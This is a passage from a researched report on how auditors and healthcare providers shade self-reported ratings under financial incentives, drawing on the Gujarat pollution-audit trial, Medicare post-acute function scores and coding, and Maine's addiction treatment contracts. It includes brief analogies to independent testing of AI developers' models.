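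### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a much larger experiment, in which the raters were professionals with their own income at stake. It was a two-year randomised trial run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the regulator. Under the ordinary system, the factory chose the auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor with a reputation for strict readings could expect to lose customers.

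The rules included safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. The regulator also punished polluters. In the year before the trial, it cut off water or electricity at least once at about 10% of the factories that later submitted audits. But it trusted the audits so little that it mostly reviewed them as a formality.

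Audit prices suggested that many auditors were not taking the measurements at all. Factories outside the reform paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the visits and laboratory tests would have cost about 40,000 rupees for a typical textile factory, the most common kind in the trial.

The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system, which differed in four ways:

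1. **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. **Payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported. This covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
3. **Re-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat 20% of the readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same points, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this might happen.
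4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories under the old system. The researchers did not warn the auditors about these visits or pass the results to the regulator. They could therefore compare auditors' readings with independent measures under both systems.

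### Readings just below the limit

The comparison under the old system shows how auditors shaded readings to fall just below a cut-off. The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, a dust that harms health, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 93% of factories as within the limit, and 73% as between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the re-checks, only 19% were in that band and 59% were above the limit.

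Clustering alone would not have proved misreporting, because factories might have cleaned their emissions just enough to comply, or the authorities might have set the limit at a level most factories could just meet. In either case, the re-checks would have clustered in the same place, but they did not.

The re-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just inside the limit was less work for an auditor than measuring and documenting a very low one. Auditors made dirty factories look cleaner and some clean ones look dirtier, which narrowed the range of reported readings. Some of this distortion probably came from saving effort as well as from pleasing the customer.

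The same thing happened with other pollutants. Across all the pollutants compared, 56% of the re-check readings were within the legal limit. The share among the auditors' readings was 29 percentage points higher.

Part of that gap might have arisen even if the auditors reported honestly, because factories knew when an auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, whereas the re-checks were a surprise. But auditors under the reformed system also arranged their visits in advance, and their readings were much closer to the re-checks.

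### Reports became more honest and factories became cleaner

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, from auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, from re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of all readings that auditors put just below the limit, compared with re-checks | 27 points | 9 points |
| Extra share of all readings that auditors put anywhere within the limit, compared with re-checks | 29 points | 5 points |

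The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more particulate readings just below the limit than appeared in the re-checks.

The same audit firms reported higher pollution when an outside fund paid them and someone might check their work, so a tendency for more honest auditors to join the reformed system does not explain the result. Nine of the 42 firms in the first year and 15 of the 34 in the second worked under both systems at once. The difference remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under one system with its own reports under the other.

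Missing reports could also bias the results, since between a quarter and just over a third of factories in each group submitted no audit in a given year. But the shares did not differ significantly between the two systems, and adjusting for the kinds of factory that failed to submit barely changed the findings.

Emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group when the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories made the largest reductions. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, since those factories had more reason to clean up once they expected accurate reports.

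The auditors' reports moved in the opposite direction. Auditors in the reformed group reported pollution levels 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than auditors under the old system did. Anyone who saw only the reports would have thought the reform had made factories dirtier. A hospital or an AI developer that begins to report honestly could likewise look worse while its real performance improves.

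### Parts of the reform that the trial cannot separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reform as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. Auditors may have become more honest because factories could no longer dismiss them, because someone might repeat their readings, or because the fee was high enough to pay for real measurements. The higher fee could also have given auditors more to lose if the regulator withdrew their certificates. This effect was probably small, since the researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

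The effect of the accuracy bonus is slightly easier to isolate because the bonus began a year later. The researchers report evidence that it improved the readings further. However, every auditor in the reformed system became eligible at the same time, so this evidence comes from a comparison over time without random assignment.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. With re-checks alone, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency because factories would still choose them. A higher fee alone would not stop a factory from paying extra for a good report, and random assignment alone would not help if the fee did not cover the work. These arguments are reasonable, but the trial did not test them. A funder that added only occasional re-checks could not assume it would get the same 80% reduction.

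### Applying the results to hospitals and AI developers

The experiments show that the same work can be rated differently when the rating's purpose or payer changes. The size of the change depends heavily on the setting, and each setting differs in important ways from hospitals and AI testing.

The supervisors in Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment inflated scores to help someone else. A nurse who rates a patient as sicker does not usually raise that patient's income, and she may not benefit herself. She is more like an auditor whose firm wants to keep a customer, except that she works directly for the hospital that earns the money. Professional duty might lead her to rate more honestly than the auditors did, or loyalty to her ward might lead her to rate less honestly.

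Repeating a clinical rating is also harder than repeating a chimney reading. The engineering colleges could take their own samples ten days later with the same equipment. A patient can change a great deal in ten days, and a second clinician scoring the original fortnight on HoNOS has to rely partly on the first team's notes. Honest clinicians also disagree about the same patient, so an auditor would need many pairs of ratings to detect a consistent shift towards the better-paid answer.

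AI developers that test their own models, or choose and pay outside testers, have some of the same conflicts of interest as factories under Gujarat's old system, and some reformers want to change who pays. An outside tester can examine exactly the same version of a model, whereas a patient may have changed by the second rating. But unlike a chimney's emissions, a model's dangerous skill may appear only after the right prompts or further training, so the second result also depends on how the tester tries to draw out the model's abilities and how much access the developer allows.

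Of these results, the fall in emissions carries over least directly. It depended on a regulator that could punish factories and on owners who could install or use better equipment. If hospitals scored severity more honestly, their earnings would change, but their patients would be just as ill on arrival. More reliable hazard tests might lead an AI developer to add safeguards sooner, but only if a bad result had consequences that the developer could not waive.

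## Two ratings of the same patient: function scores in US Medicare

Duflo and colleagues exposed inaccurate pollution readings by sending a second team to repeat them. American health care routinely produces second ratings. When a patient leaves a rehabilitation hospital for a nursing facility, hospital staff record how well the patient can walk, eat and use the toilet, and staff at the nursing facility do the same within a few days. The hospital gains from a high score and the nursing facility from a low one, so neither rating is an independent measure, but a difference between them can still be informative.

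Medicare is the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. In 2017 it spent about $60 billion on post-acute care, which helps people recover, usually after a stay in an ordinary hospital. Home health agencies provide this care at home, while skilled nursing facilities and rehabilitation hospitals admit patients. Rehabilitation hospitals give more intensive therapy than skilled nursing facilities. Long-term care hospitals treat people who still need hospital-level care.

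The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, examined how post-acute care providers rate their patients. MedPAC's *Payment issues in post-acute care* (2019) describes two uses of the ratings. The rating at admission helped set the payment, which was usually higher for a more dependent patient. The change between admission and discharge was used to measure quality, and Medicare published this measure for nursing facilities and home health agencies. In *Evaluating patient functional assessment data reported by post-acute care providers*, Carter and Tabor (2019) explained to the commission that a low score at admission could therefore help a provider in two ways, by raising the payment and by leaving more room for improvement.

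### What one step was worth

Each kind of provider had its own form. Home health agencies rated five activities for payment, nursing facilities four and rehabilitation hospitals eleven. Only toileting and transferring (for example, moving from a bed to a chair) appeared on all three lists. Long-term care hospitals also rated function, but their payment did not depend on it.

A small difference in the score could move a patient to another case-mix group:

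- A nursing facility earned 20% more for a patient in the "ultra-high rehabilitation" group with a function score of 6 instead of 5. On this scale, a higher score means more dependence. One answer could make the difference, such as recording that the patient needed "limited assistance" with an activity instead of "supervision".
- A rehabilitation hospital earned 15% more for a stroke patient with a motor score between 30.05 and 34.25 than for one between 34.25 and 38.85. These hospitals used the FIM, on which a lower score means more dependence.
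- A home health agency earned 7% more for a patient at function level 2 than at level 1, in a first or second episode of care with 10 therapy visits.

Medicare rarely checked the answers. Its contractors compared rehabilitation hospitals' forms with their medical records, but did not examine whether the level of function was accurate. MedPAC noted that medical records often support a diagnosis or the amount of therapy, but not a function score. Under Prendergast and Topel's theory, such a weak penalty for inaccuracy should allow a lot of bias.

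### Stroke patients in the most profitable hospitals

MedPAC divided rehabilitation hospitals into five equal groups by their profit margins on Medicare patients in 2013, then compared the average motor scores of each group's stroke patients at admission.

| Stroke patients | Least profitable fifth of hospitals | Most profitable fifth |
|---|---|---|
| With paralysis | 29.2 | 24.6 |
| Without paralysis | 35.3 | 29.0 |

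Patients without paralysis scored 6.3 points (18%) lower in the most profitable hospitals than in the least profitable, a gap wider than either of the payment bands above. Their scores in the most profitable hospitals were about the same as those of paralysed patients in the least profitable, although paralysis usually makes motor function worse. All else being equal, Medicare would pay the same for a patient from each of these two groups with a score of 29, although those without paralysis left hospital more than two days sooner on average.

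The most profitable rehabilitation hospitals did not seem to receive sicker patients. Their patients had lower severity scores, shorter stays and fewer exceptionally high costs in the ordinary hospitals that treated them first. Staff at those ordinary hospitals made the records before the rehabilitation hospitals could influence them.

But MedPAC chose the groups by profit, and a low score raises profit whatever its cause. Williams found that clinicians rating HoNOS differ in how harshly they score even when no payment is at stake. If rehabilitation hospitals differ in the same way, those that tend to give low scores will earn more and end up in the most profitable group. Some industry representatives attributed the scoring differences to staff training and resources, while others thought that some hospitals were responding to the payment system. The comparison is good evidence that scoring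 habits affect profits, but it does not show that hospitals adopted those habits to make money.

A change to the form also suggested that hospitals scored patients differently from one another. A 2014 law required all four kinds of provider to record the same "uniform" function items, and Medicare planned to use them to pay rehabilitation hospitals. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, estimated that the switch would leave total payments unchanged but raise payments to non-profit and hospital-based facilities and lower payments to for-profit and freestanding ones. MedPAC thought differences in scoring could explain some of this shift.

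### Home health scores improved, but hospital use did not fall

Between 2014 and 2017, home health agencies reported that a steadily growing share of their patients improved at bathing, walking and getting in and out of bed. Earlier studies had linked better function to less hospital use, so MedPAC expected hospital use to fall if these gains were real. But the share of patients admitted to hospital stayed about the same, and the share who visited an emergency department without being admitted rose slightly.

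The hospital figures came from Medicare's payment records, so agencies could not change them by rating patients differently. They are still an imperfect check on the function scores. Many people go to hospital for reasons, such as an infection, that have little to do with whether they can bathe without help, so a real but modest improvement in bathing might not change the hospital figures.

A better comparison comes from an experiment that began in January 2016, in which Medicare adjusted payments to home health agencies in nine states according to their performance, including how much their patients' function improved. According to MedPAC, an evaluation of the first year for CMS (Pozniak et al., 2018) found that agencies everywhere had reported better function after CMS introduced public star ratings, but that the reported improvement was larger in the nine states.

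Patients' recorded conditions stayed fairly stable, and the evaluators concluded that changes in coding explained at least part of the improvement. Measures that agencies did not score themselves, such as patients' experience and Medicare spending, showed either no improvement or mixed results.

This is stronger evidence than the national trend, because the star ratings applied in every state and so cannot explain an extra rise in only nine. The extra rise was not necessarily false. The evaluators said agencies may have become more accurate in scoring patients, for example after training, as well as scoring them lower at admission. Therapists could also have shifted their effort to the rewarded activities, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

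### One patient, two providers

In its most direct test, MedPAC matched a patient's discharge rating from one provider with the admission rating from the next. The two ratings had to be within three days of each other, which limited how much the patient could change in between.

The forms used different scales, so MedPAC converted the ratings for four activities (eating, transferring, toileting and walking) into points. For example, a nursing facility patient got 10 points for eating independently or with supervision, 5 for needing limited help, and 0 for needing extensive help. The total ran from 0 for a completely dependent patient to 50 for a completely independent one. MedPAC then sorted the totals into five broad levels of function.

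The table gives the results for 2017, using the forms that set payment wherever the provider had one.

| Move | Pairs of ratings | Lower level at admission | Of which two or more levels lower | Same level | Higher level at admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation hospital to home health | 17,930 | 92% | 66% | 7% | 1% |
| Long-term care hospital to home health | 8,319 | 74% | 46% | 22% | 4% |
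| Nursing facility to home health | 301,246 | 66% | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Rehabilitation hospital to nursing facility | 31,164 | 58% | 21% | 32% | 10% |
| Long-term care hospital to nursing facility | 17,750 | 34% | 10% | 52% | 14% |

Clinicians might disagree about whether a patient needs one person's help to walk or two, a distinction the FIM makes, because the answer may depend on how strong the helper is. Such disagreements should produce about as many higher ratings as lower ones, unless one kind of provider trained its staff to be stricter. In every row of the table, the second provider was far more likely to give the lower rating, a difference in the direction both providers would prefer.

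### Could the forms explain the gap?

The forms used slightly different rules for rating function. Rehabilitation hospitals recorded the patient's lowest level of function over three days, and nursing facilities recorded the lowest over seven. Long-term care hospitals recorded the patient's usual function over three days. Home health agencies recorded what they saw on the day of the assessment.

Differences in these instructions don't explain the results well. Patients who move from a rehabilitation hospital to home health should, if anything, score higher at admission, because an ordinary day is likely to be better than the worst of three days. Yet 92% scored lower. Scores should fall when patients move from a long-term care hospital to a nursing facility, because the hospital records usual function and the nursing facility records the worst, but this move had the smallest imbalance of the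 five.

However, MedPAC's conversion into points may have exaggerated the fall on entry to home health. A patient who needed supervision at meals got the full 10 points for eating on the nursing facility and rehabilitation hospital forms, but only 5 or 0 on the home health form. MedPAC found a similar spread of levels on the older items and the uniform items, but home health agencies had not yet begun to collect the uniform items. Living at home is also harder than living on a ward. In discussing hospital assessments, MedPAC noted that putting on a hospital gown is different from getting dressed in ordinary clothes. The falls are therefore largest for moves to home health, but also hardest to interpret.

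For patients who moved into nursing facilities, MedPAC could remove these differences because both providers also completed the uniform items, which used identical activities, timing and definitions.

| Move, rated on uniform items | Pairs of ratings | Lower at admission | Same | Higher at admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation hospital to nursing facility | 31,185 | 44% | 45% | 10% |
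| Long-term care hospital to nursing facility | 17,030 | 33% | 55% | 12% |

Under the common definitions, the share of patients from rehabilitation hospitals who were rated lower fell from 58% to 44%, so part of the original gap may have come from the forms or from the money attached to the payment items. The common definitions made almost no difference for patients from long-term care hospitals.

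The uniform items did not affect payment at the time, so MedPAC had expected the remaining disagreements to be evenly balanced. It suggested that they were uneven because providers were trying to look good on quality measures, or to impress hospitals and insurers that might send them patients. That is plausible, but a critic could argue that if the imbalance persists when no payment depends on the answer, something other than payment may be causing it. Patients may do worse for a few days in an unfamiliar building, among staff who do not know them. Many of those who go from a rehabilitation hospital to a nursing facility instead of home may also be recovering poorly.

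Comparing the two kinds of hospital gives some support to MedPAC's view. Rehabilitation hospitals had several quality measures based on function at discharge, while long-term care hospitals had only one, which covered patients on ventilators. Rehabilitation hospitals therefore had more reason to give high scores at discharge, and their patients' scores fell more afterward. But patients in long-term care hospitals tend to be very ill, and anyone already rated at the lowest level on leaving cannot be rated lower on arrival, which alone would make the fall look smaller for these hospitals.

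MedPAC had no group of transfers in which neither provider stood to gain, and no figures from before the incentives existed. It could show that the ratings disagree in the direction that profits the providers, by more than differences between the forms seem to explain, but not how much of the disagreement was deliberate or which provider's rating was more accurate.

### Patients without a second rating

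This comparison left out many patients. The share of discharge and admission ratings that had no match was lowest (10%) for moves from long-term care hospitals to home health and highest (27%) for moves from those hospitals to nursing facilities. MedPAC also removed about 30% of home health assessments because they were incomplete, often because the answers on eating and toileting were missing. It removed fewer than 1% of nursing facility assessments.

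A worst-case calculation indicates how much the missing ratings could matter. Suppose 27% of patients who moved from a rehabilitation hospital to a nursing facility had no pair of ratings, and all of them would have scored higher at admission. On the payment forms, 42% of all patients would still have scored lower and 34% higher. On the uniform items, slightly more would have scored higher (34%) than lower (32%). Under the same assumption, clearly more patients who moved from long-term care hospitals to nursing facilities would have scored higher than lower, even on the payment forms.

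Gaps of this size probably do not explain the imbalance, because it is very unlikely that every missing patient would have scored higher. But the gaps make the exact percentages uncertain, and MedPAC's figures do not show whether providers chose which patients to leave out.

### One patient, two sets of items

MedPAC also compared the two sets of items that the same provider completed for the same patient at admission, which removes differences between providers' buildings or staff. The comparison covered 459,923 assessments in rehabilitation hospitals and 1,868,312 in nursing facilities.

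Patients' function levels on the payment items matched their levels on the uniform items, which are used for quality reporting, less than half the time. On the uniform items, 39% of rehabilitation hospital patients and 26% of nursing facility patients scored one level higher, which means the payment items showed them as more dependent.

The definitions could account for much of this. The payment items recorded the patient's worst performance, while the uniform items recorded usual performance. A patient who usually walks alone but needs help on a bad morning should therefore score higher on the uniform items. MedPAC acknowledged that it did not know how many patients' usual and worst performance differed by a full level.

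The incentives are also less clear-cut here than MedPAC's other comparisons might suggest, because a provider that wants to show improvement has a reason to give low admission scores on the quality items too. The pattern would fit misreporting if providers cared more about payment than about quality measures, but this is the weakest of MedPAC's four comparisons.

MedPAC proposed a later test of whether providers had been skewing their answers on the payment items. If they had, their answers on the uniform items should start to resemble their answers on the old payment items once Medicare used the uniform items to set payments. This would be stronger evidence because the definitions would stay the same while the financial stake changed.

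Function scores could still separate very dependent patients from fairly independent ones, but a payment step often depended on much finer distinctions. Patients in the lowest of the five levels were older than those in the highest (78 years on average, compared with 73), far more likely to have a cognitive impairment (30% compared with 9%), and more likely to have the most severe grade of illness (22% compared with 13%). The three levels in between were harder to tell apart, with 11% of patients in each having the most severe grade.

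In April 2019, MedPAC analysts Carter and Tabor told the commission that Medicare should not use the function scores to adjust payments. MedPAC was less firm in its final chapter that June. It urged caution and said the evidence raised "serious questions" about using the scores this way, then discussed remedies such as audits and reports from patients.

### Nursing facilities had an easier way to earn more

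MedPAC based part of its argument on how readily these providers had responded to other payment rules. In 2008, for example, Medicare began paying home health agencies more for patients with "unspecified hypertension". The share of episodes with that diagnosis rose from 39.9% to 52.1% in a year, while a wider review found no significant change in how ill patients were. Medicare removed the diagnosis from the payment formula in 2011. Providers that respond so quickly when a diagnosis affects payment might be expected to do the same when a function score does.

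Bowblis and Brunt (2014) found otherwise in nursing facilities. They examined whether facilities moved patients into better-paid groups by giving more minutes of therapy or by recording patients as less able. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found "highly suggestive evidence" of the first and no evidence of the second. MedPAC's own analysis was consistent with theirs. Between 2012 and 2017, with the amount of therapy held constant, the share of days in each function group changed little, and it differed little between for-profit and other facilities.

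Therapy, by contrast, had changed a lot. Between 2000 and 2017, the share of days in the "ultra-high rehabilitation" groups rose from 8% to 62%, far faster than patients' characteristics changed. Within each group, therapy minutes clustered just above the minimum that qualified for payment. Facilities also changed the type of therapy when Medicare changed what counted. Sessions in which one therapist treated two patients at once fell from a quarter of all therapy minutes to 0.8% after Medicare stopped counting them in full.

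Bowblis and Brunt suggested that extra therapy was the easier option because there were no clinical guidelines on how much a patient should have. A facility could give more without writing anything untrue. This is gaming but not misreporting, and a therapist who would not record a false score might be willing to give another half-hour of exercises.

These findings weaken the case that nursing facilities deflated their patients' function scores at admission. If they did not, the gap between the two ratings must have come from high scores at discharge from the previous hospital, real difficulties after the move, or differences in how the two providers assess patients. The findings do not rule out a long-standing bias, because MedPAC would have seen no change over time if facilities had always scored patients a little low. They also do not apply to rehabilitation hospitals, which Medicare did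 not pay by the minute of therapy and which may have had fewer other ways to raise their payments.

### After the 2019 and 2020 payment reforms

Medicare then removed the reward for extra therapy. In October 2019 it replaced its payment system for nursing facilities with the Patient Driven Payment Model, which bases payment on diagnoses, functional ability and certain services. In January 2020 a new system for home health agencies shortened the payment period from 60 to 30 days and stopped basing payment on the number of therapy visits, as *Patient-Driven Grouping Model and Home Health Use Among Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* (2026) describes.

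Nursing facilities soon gave less therapy. *Association Between the Patient Driven Payment Model and Therapy Utilization* (Rahman, White and colleagues, 2022) studied 201,084 patients admitted after a hip fracture between January 2018 and March 2020. Therapy minutes fell by about 13%, but function scores at discharge and the likelihood of returning to hospital did not change. The facilities assigned the function scores themselves, so an unchanged score is weak evidence on its own. The unchanged rate of return to hospital makes it more believable that some of the earlier therapy had done little good.

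Payment now depended more on how ill patients appeared, and nursing facilities began to record more diagnoses. *Too Sick to be True* (Amaravadi, Prusynski and colleagues, 2026) measured this by comparing the hospital's bill with the nursing facility's bill for the same patient, across nearly 4.9 million transfers between 2018 and 2021. Patients usually moved within about two days, and the new payment model did not apply to the hospital. If patients were simply becoming sicker, diagnoses should have increased on both bills.

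After Medicare announced the reform, nursing facilities recorded 0.83 more diagnoses per patient than the hospital trend predicted, an increase of 7.1%. A score that weights diagnoses by risk of death rose by 13.6%. Among five conditions that are common and easy to leave off a bill, the probability of recording weight loss rose most, by 9.8 percentage points, followed by obesity at 7.3. The increases began before the new payments did, because facilities had a year's notice and used it to prepare. For-profit facilities increased their recorded diagnoses by a further 2.8%.

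This design is stronger than MedPAC's comparison of function scores because it follows the gap between two records over time, so any constant difference in how hospitals and nursing facilities record diagnoses cancels out. One weakness is that trends in the number of diagnoses already differed slightly between the two settings before the announcement, although the later change was much larger. Amaravadi and colleagues also could not tell false diagnoses from real ones that facilities previously had no reason to record, so many of the additional diagnoses may have been correct.

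The pandemic is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Xinran Lu and colleagues examined the records of 2,065,809 patients from January 2018 to February 2020 and also found more intensive coding and higher Medicare spending after the reform, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient-driven payments increase SNF coding, expenses*.

Medicare has since tried to estimate what the change cost. Acumen's *Quantify Case-Mix Creep Under the Patient Driven Payment Model* (2026) compared nursing facilities' recorded case mix with an estimate of what it would have been without the reform. Acumen used patients' age, previous hospital records and other characteristics to predict how much care they needed. It then extended the trend from 2017–2019 to 2024 and attributed the unexplained increase to coding. The index in the table is an average price weight, and a higher index means patients appear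 to need more expensive care.

| Part of payment | Average index in 2024 | Amount attributed to coding | Further change needed to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical therapy | 1.522 | 0.035 | +3.3% |
| Occupational therapy | 1.521 | 0.023 | +4.1% |
| Speech and language therapy | 1.814 | 0.372 | −15.9% |
| Drugs and other non-therapy items | 1.296 | 0.093 | −1.9% |
| Nursing | 1.756 | 0.271 | −10.6% |

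The last column accounts for a 4.6% payment cut that Medicare had already made over two years to bring spending back into line with the old system (Ciolek, 2023, *Changes in the Acuity of Patients Admitted to SNF*). For physical and occupational therapy, that cut removed more than the estimated growth in coding, so Acumen's method would now raise the rates. Across the whole system, removing the coding growth would lower total payments by 3.6%.

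These estimates do not separate function scores from diagnoses and services. The largest increases that Acumen listed were in medical conditions. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of stays with the condition recorded rose from 5% to 47% for malnutrition, from 4% to 21% for swallowing disorders and from 4% to 19% for depression. The estimates are smallest for physical and occupational therapy, where you might expect ratings of walking and self-care to matter most. This does not support the idea that function scores drove the increase, but it does not rule out that some scores were adjusted slightly to raise payment.

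Acumen had no comparison group, so its estimate depends heavily on the trend from three earlier years. Amaravadi and colleagues found that facilities were already recording more diagnoses in the last of those years. If so, the trend may be too steep, and Acumen may have attributed too little to coding. Other choices could have the opposite effect. For some parts of payment, Acumen treated therapy minutes as a sign of what patients needed, but facilities cut those minutes after the payment rule changed. This could have made patients seem to need less care than they did.

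Providers disputed that the growth was artificial. HFMA's *FY 2027 Skilled Nursing Facility PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) reports their argument that staff had become better at identifying conditions and that hospitals were sending sicker patients. The first explanation fits the evidence from matched bills reasonably well, but the second does not, because sicker patients should have had more diagnoses on their hospital bills too. The American Hospital Association warned that further cuts could duplicate the earlier one and penalise facilities for adapting properly to the new system. MedPAC supported an adjustment, preferably a separate one for each part of the payment. CMS (2026) made no adjustment in July 2026 and said it would consider the comments in future rules.

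David Grabowski, a Harvard health policy researcher and then a MedPAC commissioner, was more skeptical of providers. He told a commission meeting that, judging by hospital claims, he believed very little of the apparent rise in patients' needs was real, McKnight's reported. He was talking about recorded patient characteristics in general and did not separate function from diagnoses.

MedPAC's *Post-acute care* (2026) still warns that inaccurate assessments "may reflect payment and other incentives" instead of real differences between patients, and that this makes it hard to compare results within or between kinds of provider. Medicare continues to use the function ratings. Three of the 15 quality measures that HFMA lists for nursing facilities in 2027 are function scores at discharge, and the facilities' own staff still provide the ratings.

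## Before and after payment was tied to results

MedPAC had no function scores from before the scores affected payment. Other funders changed their payment rules partway through a series of records, so researchers can compare the same providers before and after the change. To distinguish between misreporting, selection and better care, researchers have also needed other evidence, such as a second record of each patient or a group of patients the new rule didn't cover.

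### Maine's contracts with addiction programmes

Maine's Office of Substance Abuse gave non-profit treatment programmes a budget each year to treat people who could not pay. In fiscal year 1993 it began to link those budgets to results:

1. Clinicians filled in a standard form for each client at admission and another at discharge. The forms covered drug and alcohol use and social functioning.
2. The Office used its own formulas to turn the forms into performance measures for each programme. Twelve of them concerned effectiveness, such as how many clients were abstinent, had a job or had avoided arrest. Others covered the amount of service delivered and the treatment of groups that the Office considered harder to help.
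3. It compared the results with minimum levels that it had negotiated with the programme beforehand.
4. It reviewed each programme once a year and could then change the next year's contract for better or worse.

The staff who treated the clients therefore also supplied the evidence the state used to judge their programme. However, the financial consequences were less immediate than in Australian hospitals. No payment was attached to any single answer, and any reward or penalty came through the next contract.

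Before anyone had published an evaluation, a task force reporting to the Maine State Legislature recommended making all the Office's agreements performance-based from July 1995 and extending the approach to several other departments by July 1997.

Carlo, Benson and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health*, reviewed 27 articles on 17 American payment schemes, including Maine's. In the first evaluation of the Maine contracts, from 1997, programmes reported more abstinence, larger reductions in drug use and better social functioning. Programmes that relied heavily on the Office for funding also delivered more of the service they had promised. Services to the harder-to-treat groups did not change.

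But the evaluators calculated the improvements in drug use and functioning from forms the clinicians filled in. More favourable reporting or clients who were easier to treat would also have produced this result.

### Splitting the reported gain in two

Lu (1999), in *Separating the True Effect from Gaming in Incentive‐Based Contracts in Health Care*, developed a way to divide the reported improvement into two parts. The true effect is what clients gained because clinicians worked harder or better under the contract. The gaming effect comes from changes in how clinicians reported. Lu's method needs at least one objective measure, meaning one that the clinicians' reporting cannot alter. In a simplified form, it rests on two equations:

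change in clinicians' reports = true effect + gaming effect

change in the objective measure = *k* × true effect

Here *k* is how much the objective measure changes when clients' true outcomes improve by one unit. Once *k* is known, the second equation gives the true effect, and subtracting that from the change in the reports gives the gaming effect.

Suppose clinicians report that 62% of clients are abstinent at discharge, up from 50% before the contract. Over the same period, the share of clients who return to treatment within a year falls by 2 percentage points. If a true rise of 10 points in abstinence normally reduces returns by 4 points, *k* is 0.4. The true rise is then 2 ÷ 0.4, or 5 points, and the other 7 points of the reported 12-point rise come from gaming.

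*k* is hard to estimate because nobody observes true abstinence. A researcher might estimate it from the relation between clinicians' reports and returns in the years before the contract, but random error in those reports would make the relation look weaker than it is. If the researcher got 0.3 instead of 0.4, the estimated true effect would rise to 6.7 points and estimated gaming would fall to 5.3. This simple approach would therefore understate the clinicians' gaming.

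Lu avoided this by treating the true outcome as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that several measures reflect, each with its own error. The correlations between the measures indicate how much error each one contains, so the method doesn't need a perfect measure of the outcome or a team of inspectors to repeat readings, as one did in Gujarat.

Lu found evidence of gaming in Maine that persisted in most sensitivity analyses, which repeat a calculation under different assumptions. Carlo and colleagues report Lu's result as an increase in gaming but don't say how large it was. The result is therefore good evidence that reporting changed, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement was false.

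The method also depends on the contract leaving *k* unchanged. In the invented example, a programme might start telephoning former clients to invite them back if they relapse. More clients would return, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that fewer had recovered and that clinicians had exaggerated. Admitting people with milder addictions causes a different problem. The reports and the objective measure both improve, and the researcher will count the improvement as a true effect unless they adjust for the change in clients. Lu's method can therefore separate misreporting from better care and easier clients, but it needs further information to tell those two apart.

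### Reports to the state and notes in the file

Clinicians in Maine also kept clinical records, which the state did not use to calculate performance. In *Financial Incentives and Gaming in Alcohol Treatment*, Lu and Ma (2006) looked for misreporting before and after the contract began, using two sets of data on about 700 alcohol treatment episodes between 1990 and 1995.

The National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, funded the work. Its grant record, NIH (2001), describes a plan to compare what clinicians told the state with data the researchers had collected from clinical records. The researchers would look at how often clients drank before admission and at discharge, whether they were abstinent, how they progressed and how much they cut down. They would count a systematic difference between the two sources as gaming.

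A single mismatch is weak evidence of misreporting. If the notes mention two drinking bouts in the past month and the discharge form records abstinence, the clinician may have ticked the wrong box. Careless errors should go in both directions and be about as common before the contract as after it. Misreporting for the contract should produce errors that mostly make the programme look better and become more common once the contract begins.

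Carlo and colleagues report that Lu and Ma found gaming increased under the contract, but again do not say by how much. A sample of 700 episodes would give only a rough estimate. If half of the episodes came after the contract began and about a fifth of all forms were more flattering than the notes, the 95% margin of error on the change in that share would be about 6 percentage points either way. It would be wider if clinicians in the same programme had similar habits. A study of this size can detect a large shift in reporting but could easily miss a small one.

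Clinical notes are not a fully independent measure either, because the staff who have an interest in the report may also write the notes. If a clinician records a relapse as a minor lapse in both, the two records will agree. The comparison is therefore more likely to miss gaming than to indicate it falsely, which makes a positive result more convincing. It also largely avoids the problem of selection, since both records describe the same client, but it can't show whether treatment improved.

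The grant plan also included the question of whether clinicians gamed for money or because they thought a client needed help. The second motive resembles that of the supervisor in Prendergast and Topel's model, who distorts a score out of concern for the person rated. At admission, both motives could lead a clinician to exaggerate a client's drinking, either to leave more room for improvement or to secure the client a place in treatment. Near the end of treatment, however, a clinician who wants to keep a client in care has a reason to report more drinking than the notes show, while one who wants to protect the programme's budget has a reason to report less.

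### Fewer severe clients in outpatient programmes

Shen (2003) examined whether Maine's programmes had also improved their results by treating people who were easier to help. The same outpatient programmes could treat clients funded by either the Office or Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The contract gave programmes a reason to avoid severe cases among the Office's clients but not among Medicaid clients. Anything that changed addiction across Maine, such as a new drug or a recession, should have affected both groups.

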